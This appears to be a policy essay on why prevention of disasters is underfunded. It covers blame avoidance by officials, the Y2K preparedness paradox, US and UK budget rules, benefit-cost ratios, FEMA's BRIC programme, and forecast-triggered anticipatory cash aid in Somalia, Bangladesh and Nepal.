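An official who cares mainly about avoiding blame will not follow the cost-loss rule. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, modelled a politician who can lose office if she does nothing and the disaster happens, or if she acts and voters discover that the threat was never real. Sometimes voters cannot find out whether it was real. If a floodgate holds back all the water, for example, they may never know whether there would have been a flood.

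Let p be the probability of disaster without action, and y the chance that voters never learn whether the action was necessary. Doing nothing costs her the election with probability p. Acting costs her the election with probability (1 − p) × (1 − y). She is therefore safer acting when

p > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If voters always learn whether a threat was real, the politician should act only when the probability of disaster is above 50%. If they learn this half the time, her threshold is 33%, and if they never learn it, she should act however small the risk. For society, spending $50 million to avert a $400 million loss is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 12.5%. The politician's threshold does not depend on the cost or the loss. She will therefore reject cheap precautions against unlikely catastrophes if a false alarm would be obvious, and approve precautions that are not worth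 their cost if voters would never find out whether the threat was real.

Doing nothing is less dangerous for a politician than it is in the model, which assumes that voters always remove her after a disaster she failed to prevent. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reviews a long dispute over how voters react to disasters. Some researchers find that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods that nobody could have stopped, while others find that voters judge incumbents on their response. Healy and Malhotra found that the damage itself had no significant effect on voting.

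Political scientists call this behaviour blame avoidance, and it affects appointed officials too. David Sencer, who had recommended the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, lost his job as director of the Center for Disease Control the following year. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that blame had also influenced their agency's priorities. After an earthquake in California in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on FEMA's failure to help victims, so it concentrated more on relief. In the run-up to the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By the 2004 election this had fallen to 5 cents, even including large new grants to fire departments.

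### Who pays and who benefits

Agencies may neglect a threat because it falls outside their main job or conflicts with it. The US preparedness programmes in Healy and Malhotra's data belonged to FEMA and the departments of agriculture, defence, the interior and justice, among others, and each had other priorities. When BSE appeared in Britain, the agriculture ministry had to both support farmers and keep food safe. A strong public warning would have helped keep food safe at the expense of farmers.

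Voters may not know whom to hold responsible either. In *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin surveyed residents of the US South Atlantic and Gulf coasts, who assigned governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. Officials who expect little blame for neglecting preparedness have less reason to work on it.

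Even when responsibility is clear, the body that pays for prevention may receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose the earlier measure is a city levee that costs $50 million and averts $400 million of damage. It passes the cost-loss test when the chance of a flood is 14%. But if the national government would cover 75% of the damage, the levee saves the city only $14 million on average. A sensible city treasurer would refuse to fund it, and if a flood came, national taxpayers would pay for most of the damage. The national government could fix this by contributing to the levee or by making some of its relief conditional on local preparation.

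Deliberately burning undergrowth to prevent larger wildfires involves a similar mismatch. Fishman and Klunover cite research that links the lack of such burning in California to the cost of labour and equipment and the risk of damaging property. Whoever lights the fire bears these costs and risks, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never know that a larger fire would have reached them.

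Industries that would have to pay for prevention have an even more direct reason to resist it. Asbestos and CFC producers could each lose a great deal from regulation, so they had good reason to fund research, lobby and dispute the evidence. Far more people would have benefited from regulation, but each had less at stake and most did not know they would benefit. Governments should not assume that such companies are wrong, though, since some warnings, like the one about saccharin, are false alarms.

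An industry's position can change when prevention creates a market for its products, as happened with chemical companies when carmakers promised to buy CFC substitutes. Giving companies such an incentive is usually easier than persuading them that the warning is true.

### The year 2000 problem

Successful preparation can make a threat look as if it had never been serious. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would have read "00" as 1900. One of those programmers, Bob Bemer, published a warning in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the 1990s.

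The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many companies used the deadline to replace old computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

On 1 January 2000, power, telephones and banks kept working almost everywhere. But the US military lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and monitoring equipment malfunctioned at several Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. The most serious known harm was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

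Sceptics soon pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less than the United States but also had few serious problems. Many small businesses and schools in countries that spent heavily had done nothing and been fine. The economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money was wasted or misdirected, and that organisations could have waited for many systems to fail and then fixed them.

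Defenders of the spending replied that countries that had spent little also relied less on computers. They had started late, when repairs were cheaper and better understood, and benefited from corrected software that American companies sold worldwide. Some of their failures may have gone unreported.

Programmers found and fixed real faults in banking and payroll systems before the deadline, and a bank cannot safely wait for its accounts to fail. But some of the small businesses that did nothing must have depended on computers as much as their neighbours did, so at least some of the checking was unnecessary. Comparing countries cannot show how much was unnecessary, because they differed in too many other ways. A better test would have been to run unrepaired copies of important systems past the date, with no real customers attached, and publish the results. Anyone preparing for a threat could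 plan a similar test, or at least keep a public record of the faults they find and fix.

Warnings rarely attract this much money before the harm arrives. Fear of blame often prevents such spending, but here it probably encouraged it. Everyone knew the date, each manager was responsible for particular systems, and US regulators required listed companies to disclose how ready they were. Managers would have had no excuse if their systems failed, but they were unlikely to be singled out for spending too much because many others did the same.

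Afterwards, many people thought the whole effort had been foolish because no disaster had happened. That reaction can weaken support for the next precaution, and even careful people can draw the wrong lesson. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that taking too little care is often the result of rational calculation, and that good experiences can mislead people who do not understand the real risk. A city that has not flooded for thirty years may have good levees or may just have been lucky, and most residents cannot tell which.

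### What an advocate can change

Advocates can do little about the timing of elections, but they can make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, FEMA ran Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the planning. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. The government cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with reducing the damage from that earthquake.

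A long project needs results that people can see before it is finished. A flood programme could publish the number of homes it has protected each year, or invite reporters to watch a test of the gates. Independent auditors should check the figures, because the programme's managers have an interest in making it look successful. The audits would also give suspicious voters some of the evidence they lack in Gailmard and Patty's model.

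The politician who approves a levee may have left office by the time it stops a flood, so it helps to share the credit at the start. Sponsors from several parties can announce the project together, and each can open a completed stage. An opposition politician who has taken some of the credit will also find it harder to call the project a waste. Short also advises officials to make such projects bipartisan and to explain the losses and suffering they would avoid. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, avoiding losses and suffering was the most persuasive reason to put prevention first, ahead of efficiency. Advocates should therefore probably start with the people a project would protect and discuss the benefit-cost ratio later.

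Prevention is likely to get its most reliable support from people who benefit before any disaster happens. In the United States, communities that do more than the minimum to prevent flood damage can earn their residents a discount of 5% to 45% on federal flood insurance. A homeowner then saves money every year, even if there is no flood, and has a reason to object if the council stops maintaining the flood defences.

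## Getting money for a future risk into a public budget

Even a politician who wants to pay for prevention has to get the money through budget rules that suit existing costs better than possible ones. A finance ministry can budget for schools by adjusting what it spent last year, but it has no such figure for a flood that has not happened. If a levee prevents the flood, the money saved never appears in anyone's accounts.

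### A levee in the American budget

Suppose a US agency wants $50 million for a levee. A flood that would cause $400 million of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the levee would prevent $8 million of damage a year on average. To get money for the fiscal year that starts in October 2028, the agency has to begin in early 2027. It sends its bid to its department, which sends a combined bid to the White House budget office that autumn. The president's request goes to Congress early in 2028, and subcommittees in each chamber then divide up the money.

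The levee is at a disadvantage because of the baseline, the level of spending that proposals are measured against. For programmes that Congress funds each year, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent estimates, sets the baseline at the latest year's funding plus inflation. Continuing an existing programme therefore appears to add no cost, while the levee's full cost counts as an increase. Congress has also not passed all its regular spending bills on time since 1996. When it is late, it usually extends the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months and forbids most new projects in the meantime, which can delay the levee by half a year without anyone having decided against it.

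CBO also estimates, or "scores", what a bill would do to federal spending and revenue, usually over ten years at most. Suppose the levee takes three years to build and then lasts fifty, and that federal relief would otherwise cover a quarter of the damage. Without discounting, its average savings are:

| Saving | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| All damage avoided over the levee's life | $400 million |
| Federal relief avoided over the levee's life | $100 million |
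| Federal relief avoided within the ten-year window | $14 million |
| Normal credit in the CBO score | Nothing |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) normally gives a prevention bill no credit for reducing future disaster relief, because a future Congress would have to vote for that relief and CBO cannot subtract money that nobody has approved. Without this rule, agencies could pay for almost anything with savings that never arrived. In 2007 CBO estimated that one FEMA grant programme avoided about $3 of losses for every $1 spent, but that study did not change how it scores bills.

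The savings may also go to a different part of government from the one that paid. The subcommittee that funds FEMA has a fixed total to divide among disaster work, border security, the Coast Guard and other services. If a levee later saves money on farm relief or rebuilt housing, other subcommittees benefit.

Disaster relief is largely exempt from the budget limits that apply to preparedness. FEMA pays for relief from the Disaster Relief Fund, which Congress funds each year and adds to through supplemental appropriations after a large disaster. Federal law capped most annual spending from 2012 to 2021 and again in 2024 and 2025, but the cap rose by the amount of any money that Congress and the president designated as emergency spending. Preparedness spending usually had to fit under the cap. When the fund runs low, FEMA postpones longer-term work, including mitigation (measures that reduce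 future damage), as it did in August 2023 and August 2024.

Supplemental money comes quickly once everyone can see the harm. Congress approved about $62 billion within ten days of Hurricane Katrina's landfall in 2005. It acted much more slowly on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that causes birth defects. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, while the virus was spreading in Latin America. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, two months after officials confirmed that mosquitoes were infecting people in Florida. In the meantime, the government took more than $500 million from its Ebola budget to respond to Zika.

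Chris Currie, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, said in Federal News Network's *GAO reviews how FEMA is helping disaster survivors recover* (2026) that FEMA had spent almost $400 billion on disaster assistance in eight to nine years. That is roughly $47 billion a year, compared with the about $1.2 billion a year offered by FEMA's largest competitive programme for work before disasters.

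### How Britain differs

British departments have less trouble with the annual cycle. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's spending limits for several years, with separate limits for day-to-day spending and for capital, such as buildings and equipment. The June 2025 review set most day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. A department can therefore plan a flood defence that takes three years to build without having to request the money each year.

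If a warning arrives just after a spending review, any response to it has to compete for money already promised to something else. A department also has little reason to spend its own budget on measures that save money for others. In England, for example, the environment department pays for most large flood defences, while much of the benefit goes to households, insurers, councils and railways.

The Treasury keeps a reserve for costs that are unforeseen, unavoidable and too large for a department to absorb. This test suits emergencies but makes preparedness hard to fund. The government's public register of risks has included a pandemic since 2008, so a department that wants to prepare for one cannot call the cost unforeseen. Funding limits loosen once a pandemic arrives. In March 2020, for example, Parliament raised the ceiling on a fund that advances cash to departments from 2% to 50% of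 the previous year's spending.

### The ratios in the bids

Because formal scores leave out most of the benefit, advocates attach a ratio of benefits to costs. The most popular American one is that federal grants save $6 for every $1 spent. It comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), a summary of a study of 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal bodies. The grants paid to buy out flood-prone houses, strengthen buildings against earthquakes, and add storm shutters, safe rooms and fire-resistant roofs. Researchers estimated the losses that this work would eventually prevent, discounted later savings at the government's cost of borrowing, and divided the total by the cost:

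| Benefit | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress avoided | 68.1 |
| Property damage avoided | 58.1 |
| Living expenses and direct business interruption | 12.9 |
| Insurance costs | 10.5 |
| Indirect business interruption | 6.3 |
| Loss of public services | 2.0 |
| Total benefit | 157.9 |
| Total cost | 27.4 |

The total benefit is 5.8 times the cost, which the National Institute of Building Sciences rounds to 6. Without the value placed on avoided deaths, injuries and stress, the ratio is 3.3. The difference is much larger for wind. In the Institute's longer set of fact sheets, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), the wind grants cost $13.6 billion and bring $70 billion of benefits, but $62 billion of that comes from avoided deaths, injuries and stress. The remaining $8 billion is 59 cents for each dollar spent. Saving lives is a good reason to build storm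 shelters, but the government does not get $6 back in cash for each dollar it spends. The Institute estimates that grants for public buildings save the federal treasury almost $1 billion a year. Grants of all kinds cost about $1.2 billion a year.

The discount rate matters about as much. A steady saving over 75 years is worth 2.7 times as much at a 2% rate as at 7%, so a ratio of 6 at 2% would fall to about 2.2 at 7%. The White House budget office long prescribed 7%. The Institute asks whether that rate "make[s] economic and ethical sense" and how CBO could improve its methods to capture future benefits.

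The Institute's 2005 study found a ratio of 4, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk. Part of the increase since then comes from new assumptions. EESI, an environmental policy group in Washington, reports that a 2018 edition assumed buildings would last 75 years instead of 50 and added the costs of post-traumatic stress and lost public services. These changes are reasonable, but because of them, the higher ratio does not show that grants have become more effective. Some funders also had an interest in the result. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) lists FEMA, which ran many of the grants, and the International Code Council, which publishes building codes, among the funders of earlier editions.

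Like Healy and Malhotra's $15, the ratio is an average, and the next project may return much less. Suppose a $100 million programme spends half its money on projects that return $9 per dollar and half on projects that return $3. Its average return is $6 per dollar, but if it funded the best projects first, an extra dollar would return at most $3. The published averages also vary by hazard, from $7 per dollar for river floods to $5 for wind and $3 for earthquakes and wildfires. Within the wind programme, storm shelters that double as school gyms return about $8 per dollar, and shutters on ordinary public buildings about $3.50. The same researchers found that burning undergrowth around reservoirs to keep the water clean after a wildfire would probably not be worth the cost.

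A project needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 to qualify for FEMA's mitigation grants, according to RAND, a research institute. The rule screens out some poor projects, but it favours places with expensive buildings, because protecting a $1 million house counts for more than protecting a $100,000 one. Headwaters Economics, a research group that works with rural communities, gives the example of Richwood, West Virginia, a town of 2,100 people where 43% of properties face severe flood risk. The town has sought money for flood protection from three federal agencies for 50 years, but every application failed because its property values were too low to produce a high enough ratio.

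A good bid therefore gives the project's own benefit-cost ratio, with and without the value of lives, at both a low and a high discount rate. This ratio will usually be below 6, but an official who checks it will find it correct. The bid also states how much cash will return to the treasury, and when.

### BRIC, a protected fund

The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) was an attempt to fund prevention without having to compete for money in each year's budget. The first Trump administration's first budget proposed halving FEMA's grants for work before disasters (Insurance Journal, 2018). In 2018, Trump signed a law that tied these grants to spending on disaster relief. After each major disaster, the president may set aside from the Disaster Relief Fund an amount equal to 6% of the estimated federal aid under seven sections of the main disaster law. If that aid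 comes to $10 billion, $600 million can go to prevention elsewhere without a separate vote.

FEMA launched BRIC in 2020 to distribute the money. Declaring COVID-19 a major disaster in every state greatly increased the set-aside, and in 2021 Congress added another $1 billion over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, gives these results as of March 2026:

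| Fiscal year | Requested | Selected for funding | Formally committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million |
| 2021 | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million |
| 2022 | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million |

Communities asked for more than three times the money FEMA offered, but the programme was very slow even before anyone tried to cancel it. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a post on a blog that criticises federal agencies, summarises a GAO audit. By March 2025, FEMA had reimbursed communities only $62 million and completed 37 grants. It typically took FEMA seven to nine months to review an application and award the money.

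On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). Two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump in 2024. In May, FEMA told a House committee that it had made the money set aside for prevention available again within the Disaster Relief Fund, so it could be spent on relief.

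Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then declared to the court that the agency had not ended the programme, "contrary to publicity otherwise". The dispute continued for eight months:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 August 2025 | Judge Richard Stearns bars the government from spending BRIC money on anything else |
| 11 December 2025 | He rules that the government ended BRIC unlawfully |
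| 17 February 2026 | The states return to court because FEMA has given no timetable for restoring it |
| 6 March 2026 | He gives FEMA 21 days to invite new applications |
| 25 March 2026 | FEMA offers $1 billion for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined |

The December ruling protected the programme but did not require FEMA to approve any particular grant, or prevent it from replacing BRIC. FEMA also changed the grant terms, ending payments for mitigation planning and, in a FEMA bulletin (2026), limiting each applicant to 15% of the available money. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee objected to other conditions that they considered unrelated to disasters, such as a requirement to submit résumés.

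By late 2026 FEMA's BRIC grant program was open but paying out little money. CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026) reports a national backlog of $2.2 billion. Sources in emergency management said FEMA had not approved any pending BRIC project in California that year, although it had just invited more applications. FEMA has accepted GAO's recommendations and says it is looking for ways to speed up reviews.

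Cancelling the programme made the delays worse, although FEMA's complaint about bureaucracy was fair. The programme awarded nothing for eleven months, and Currie said some projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. San Bernardino County, which is waiting for $15 million for flood control, expects to stay within budget because it allowed for five years of rising prices when it applied. Any community that relies on such a grant should do the same.

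The law allows the president to transfer the 6% set-aside but does not require it. The Congressional Research Service found no new transfers between March 2025 and its briefing in April 2026. The lawsuit protected money already in the programme, but the programme will shrink if nothing replaces what it spends. A stronger law would make the transfer compulsory, keep the money in a separate account and set deadlines for deciding on applications.

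### Other ways to protect the money

Each of the main remedies solves a different budget problem, and governments have found ways to weaken all of them:

| Remedy | What it fixes | How a government can weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-aside from relief | Prevention does not need a new vote every year | Stop the transfers, or return the money to relief |
| Multi-year money | Agencies can sign contracts that outlast one budget | Cancel later years, or move unspent money |
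| Standing contingency fund | Officials can respond before the legislature votes | Leave it empty, or abolish it |
| Separate limit for prevention | Urgent services cannot easily absorb the money | Relabel ordinary work, or permit transfers |
| Advance purchase commitment | Companies invest because they know someone will buy | Promise too little, or divert the money before signing contracts |

Multi-year funding suits work with a long lead time. In 2015 the British government began planning English flood defences in six-year programmes, so engineers could schedule work across several budgets. But a multi-year commitment also leaves a large unspent balance, which later politicians may want to use for something else. For the decade from 2004, the US Congress provided $5.6 billion to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other weapons, mainly to assure companies that there would be a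 market. It later moved more than $1 billion of that money to other purposes, including research and pandemic influenza.

A contingency fund is useful only if it contains money. The United States has had a Public Health Emergency Fund since 1983, but the fund held about $57,000 when Zika arrived in 2016. Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, dated from the 1990s and, by contrast, had legal protection. The government had to budget at least 0.4% of federal spending for it and related funds. But in 2020 the legislature abolished the trust that held FONDEN's savings, along with about a hundred others, and relief went back to depending on the annual budget. Some funds can release money on a forecast, which gives officials more time, but even a full fund cannot replace early investment in things that take years to build.

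In 2023 the British think tank Demos proposed a separate spending limit for prevention. Departments already have one limit for day-to-day spending and one for capital, and Demos wanted a third so that ministers could not quietly cut prevention to cover this year's shortfall. The 2025 spending review did not adopt the idea. Experience with capital budgets suggests it would help only if the Treasury enforced the limit. Between 2014–15 and 2018–19, the health department moved £4.3 billion from its capital budget to day-to-day spending with the Treasury's agreement. The definition of prevention would also matter. If the limit covered everything from youth clubs to pandemic vaccines, preparations for rare catastrophes could still lose funding to programmes with results that ministers can show within a year.

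Money for advance purchases is harder to divert once a government has signed a contract. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received an extra payment for each dose, but only after they had supplied a suitable vaccine. This worked partly because pneumococcal disease was already killing children, so demand was certain. If a disease may never arrive, a company cannot count on selling doses to recover its investment. The buyer has to pay the company to keep a factory ready, and that payment looks like waste in years without an outbreak.

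### What foundations can do first

A foundation is well placed to pay for early work that a government would find hard to justify. It has no budget baseline, official cost estimate or election to worry about, and its board can approve a grant within weeks. If the warning proves false, the foundation loses the money, but no minister has to resign. However, few foundations can afford the full measure, and none can compel anyone to comply with it.

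A foundation can pay for research on a future risk before the government pays to reduce it, as happened at the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, funded research on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. In November 1991 its president, David Hamburg, brought some of the researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within weeks, Congress allowed the government to spend up to $400 million of the existing defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The foundation's work was only part of the reason, since a failed coup in Moscow that August had already alarmed Nunn. But its researchers had a plan ready when Congress was willing to listen, and using existing defence money avoided a fight over a new appropriation.

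The B612 Foundation, which works on asteroid risk, could not raise enough from donors to build a large infrared telescope. It announced the private project in 2012, at a cost of about $450 million, but raised only a small fraction of that, and NASA ended its support agreement in 2015. The foundation did better with a cheaper project, software that searches old telescope images for asteroids nobody had noticed, and in 2022 it announced more than 100 discoveries. The large infrared telescope for finding asteroids is now a NASA project, NEO Surveyor.

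Foundations can also help communities obtain public money. Headwaters Economics points out that a full benefit-cost analysis for FEMA typically requires expertise in engineering, mapping and hazard modelling, which poor and rural communities may not have. A foundation could pay an engineer to prepare one for very little compared with the cost of a flood defence. It can also keep a pilot going when the government stalls. The county that includes Placerville, California, spent three years preparing to protect more than 500 homes from wildfire, largely with federal money. NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) found that the project had then waited more than a year for FEMA to approve its plan. A modest private grant could have paid for work on the first few dozen homes, to test whether the method worked.

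A government may treat private money as a reason to withdraw its own. Before a pilot begins, the foundation and the agency should agree in writing what result would justify expanding it, which budget would fund the expansion, and in what year. The agency can then include the cost in its next budget request while the pilot is still running. If it waits for the final report, the US budget cycle alone can delay funding by another year and a half.

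## Releasing money when a forecast crosses a threshold

Officials with a full contingency fund can still lose months deciding whether to use it. Aid agencies try to avoid this delay through anticipatory action, which means using a forecast to fund and deliver help before a disaster peaks, under a plan agreed in advance. The plan includes a trigger, an observable condition that releases the money. Donors and officials debate the condition before there is an emergency so that they do not have to when the forecast arrives.

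### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

The 2011 famine in Somalia did much to persuade aid agencies that better forecasts were not enough. In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) predicted poor rains, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). It soon added that herders in the south and centre of the country were likely to run very short of food. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) counts eleven months of warnings, including a specific warning of famine in March 2011.

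The United Nations declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. On 3 August, FSNAU, a UN-run food security unit, declared famine in three more (*Famine declared in three new areas of Southern Somalia*, 2011). Substantial money began to arrive only after the first declaration, according to PreventionWeb's *Aid policy*. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* cites an estimate that the food crisis of 2010–12 killed about 256,000 people, half of them children under five.

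Donors were in effect using the famine declaration as their trigger, which was a bad choice because the criteria for a famine include a death rate of at least two people per 10,000 a day. In a population of one million, that means at least 200 deaths a day before anyone can declare a famine. But FSNAU noted in August that access to food in the three new areas had passed the famine threshold earlier in the year. If donors had agreed beforehand to act on access to food, they would have started sooner.

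Earlier money would not have solved every problem. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, blame the war above all for turning a drought into a famine. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, a summary of their article, adds that the US government used anti-terrorism laws to keep aid out of the south. Even if donors had agreed on a perfect trigger, they could still have had no legal way to deliver food there.

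*Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) describes how the rains failed again in late 2016 and in 2017. In January 2017 FEWS NET warned of a possible famine, and this time donors gave large sums within months. The drought still drove many people from their homes and led to epidemics, but the UN never declared a famine. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* describes the response as more proactive than before. The early money probably helped, but aid workers could also reach more of the country than in 2011. Donors also had a recent famine in mind, and a plan with a trigger is meant to release money even when they don't.

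### From forecast to payment

An aid worker interviewed by allAfrica in 2025 called planning the longest and most detailed part of anticipatory action. A United Nations pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020 followed the usual five steps. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe it in detail:

1. **Choose the forecast.** The agencies used forecasts of the river's flow at one measuring station, where they had proved very accurate.
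2. **Set the trigger.** It had two stages. Preparations would begin if, ten days ahead, there was more than a 50% chance of a flow that the river reaches about one year in five. Payments would begin if, five days ahead, forecasters expected the water to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.
3. **Agree the actions.** The World Food Programme (WFP) would send very poor households 4,500 taka each by mobile phone, enough for about two weeks' food.
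4. **Lodge the money.** The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had already agreed to pay.
5. **Release it without a new decision.** When the forecast crossed the second threshold, WFP was committed to paying.

The forecast crossed the first threshold on 4 July, and staff began phoning households on existing lists to check their details. It crossed the second on 11 July. More than half of the households received their money on 14 July, three days before the river was due to peak at the station. After the floods of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

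The two-stage trigger let WFP do the slow but cheap work before it was sure of a flood. Even so, it aimed to pay 40,000 households but paid only 23,434. It had time to contract only one mobile payment company, and many people had no working account with that company. An agency could avoid most of these problems by registering people before the flood season.

### How sensitive a trigger should be

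A sensitive trigger catches more disasters but also causes more false alarms. Suppose an agency tests two triggers on twenty years of records, and each activation costs $10 million:

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 6 | 3 |
| Real events caught | 4 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | $60 million | $30 million |
| Net benefit if acting early averts $20 million per event | $20 million | $30 million |
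| Net benefit if acting early averts $40 million per event | $100 million | $90 million |

Let B be the loss, in millions of dollars, that acting early averts in each real event. The loose trigger is worth 4B − 60 and the strict one 3B − 30, so the loose one is better only if

4B − 60 > 3B − 30, or B > 30.

Acting early therefore has to avert more than $30 million per event to justify the loose trigger. This follows from applying the cost-loss rule to the three extra activations, only one of which is followed by a real event. An agency that looked only at the loose trigger could easily miss this, because that trigger covers its costs once B exceeds $15 million. At $20 million it would look like a success, even though the strict trigger would do better.

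The threshold is lower if a false alarm does some good. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent to poor households still helps them if no flood comes. Evacuating a city unnecessarily has no such benefit. If the cash does $4 million worth of good per false alarm, the loose trigger is better once B exceeds $22 million.

If the agency would spend the same $10 million on relief after missing an event, the only extra cost of the loose trigger is the $20 million for the two false alarms. But late relief also averts some of the loss, so the loose trigger is better only if early help averts at least $20 million more than the same help would if it came late.

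These figures are rough, because twenty years of records contain few disasters. One more false alarm would raise the cost of using the original threshold from $30 million to $40 million. Disasters can also come close together, and three activations would empty a $30 million fund.

### What early cash achieves

To choose between triggers, an agency needs to know how much acting early averts, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this. The Bangladesh pilot was not a randomised experiment. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 from the same lists that it could not pay because they had no working account with the right company. They surveyed both groups by phone ten to twelve weeks later, and asked a smaller sample about hunger after five months:

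| Outcome | Not selected | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The fall in hunger is the most striking result but also the least certain, because it relies on what people remembered five months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 36%, compared with 62% in the published version. After five months, adults in the selected households were still eating better, but life satisfaction and children's meals no longer differed between the groups.

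Households with a working account might have coped better even without the money. They were slightly better educated, though welfare gains were similar among people with no schooling. The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the warning that came with it, since only 60% of the unpaid households said they had heard that a flood was coming. The main limitation for choosing a trigger is that the study compares early cash with no cash, whereas the usual alternative is to pay later.

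*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial comparing early and late cash payments in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Within each country, every household received the same amount, and only the payment date varied. In Nepal, the early villages began receiving $115 per household two days after a flood peaked in October 2022, and the others were paid about six weeks after the peak. In Bangladesh, the early villages received $41 per household two days before a peak in July 2024, and the rest waited one or two months.

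Before the later payments arrived, households in the early villages scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and 6.8% lower on an index of coping measures such as skipping meals. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh, they had saved $3 more and borrowed $9 less. Once the other households had been paid, the differences mostly disappeared and had not returned by the last survey, about eight months after the flood in Nepal and three in Bangladesh.

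Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain, because the early households were better off for several weeks and no worse off later. That seems right, but the gain is modest, and there is little evidence that early cash prevented lasting harm. The trial may understate the benefit, since WFP's ordinary flood aid often takes two or three months to arrive. In Nepal, even the early cash arrived too late to help people prepare. But WFP chose all the recipients before the floods, so the trial does not measure how much money early action would send to places that then stay dry.

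In northeast Nigeria, a randomised evaluation by the International Rescue Committee found that households paid before a flood prepared more and invested more in productive assets than those paid after its peak. The organisation distributes this kind of aid, so it is not a neutral evaluator. In *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis*, Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues (2025) studied camps for displaced people in South Sudan, where families received cash at the start of a severe flood and used it to strengthen their shelters. Theft and conflict in the camps fell, but household welfare did not improve substantially.

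The results justify paying early where forecasts are accurate and the money would be paid out anyway. An agency cannot yet tell from them whether acting early averts $20 million or $40 million in losses per event, so it cannot use them to choose between a loose trigger and a strict one.

### How much money is ready

Most aid agencies still pay after a disaster happens. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* reports that less than 1% of international humanitarian aid in 2023 went to the budgets of anticipatory action plans. It cites earlier research that found about 20% of humanitarian responses between 2014 and 2017 dealt with crises that agencies could have anticipated.

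In 2024, agencies released $111 million of the $248 million they had agreed in advance, and reached 17 million people, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. The unspent $137 million does not indicate a failure, because a fund should keep its money when no forecast crosses the threshold. The yearly totals come from PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*, the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2024* and the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026):

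| Year | Activations | Money released | Average per activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 47 | $54 million | $1.1 million |
| 2023 | 98 | $198 million | $2.0 million |
| 2024 | 121 | $111 million | $0.9 million |
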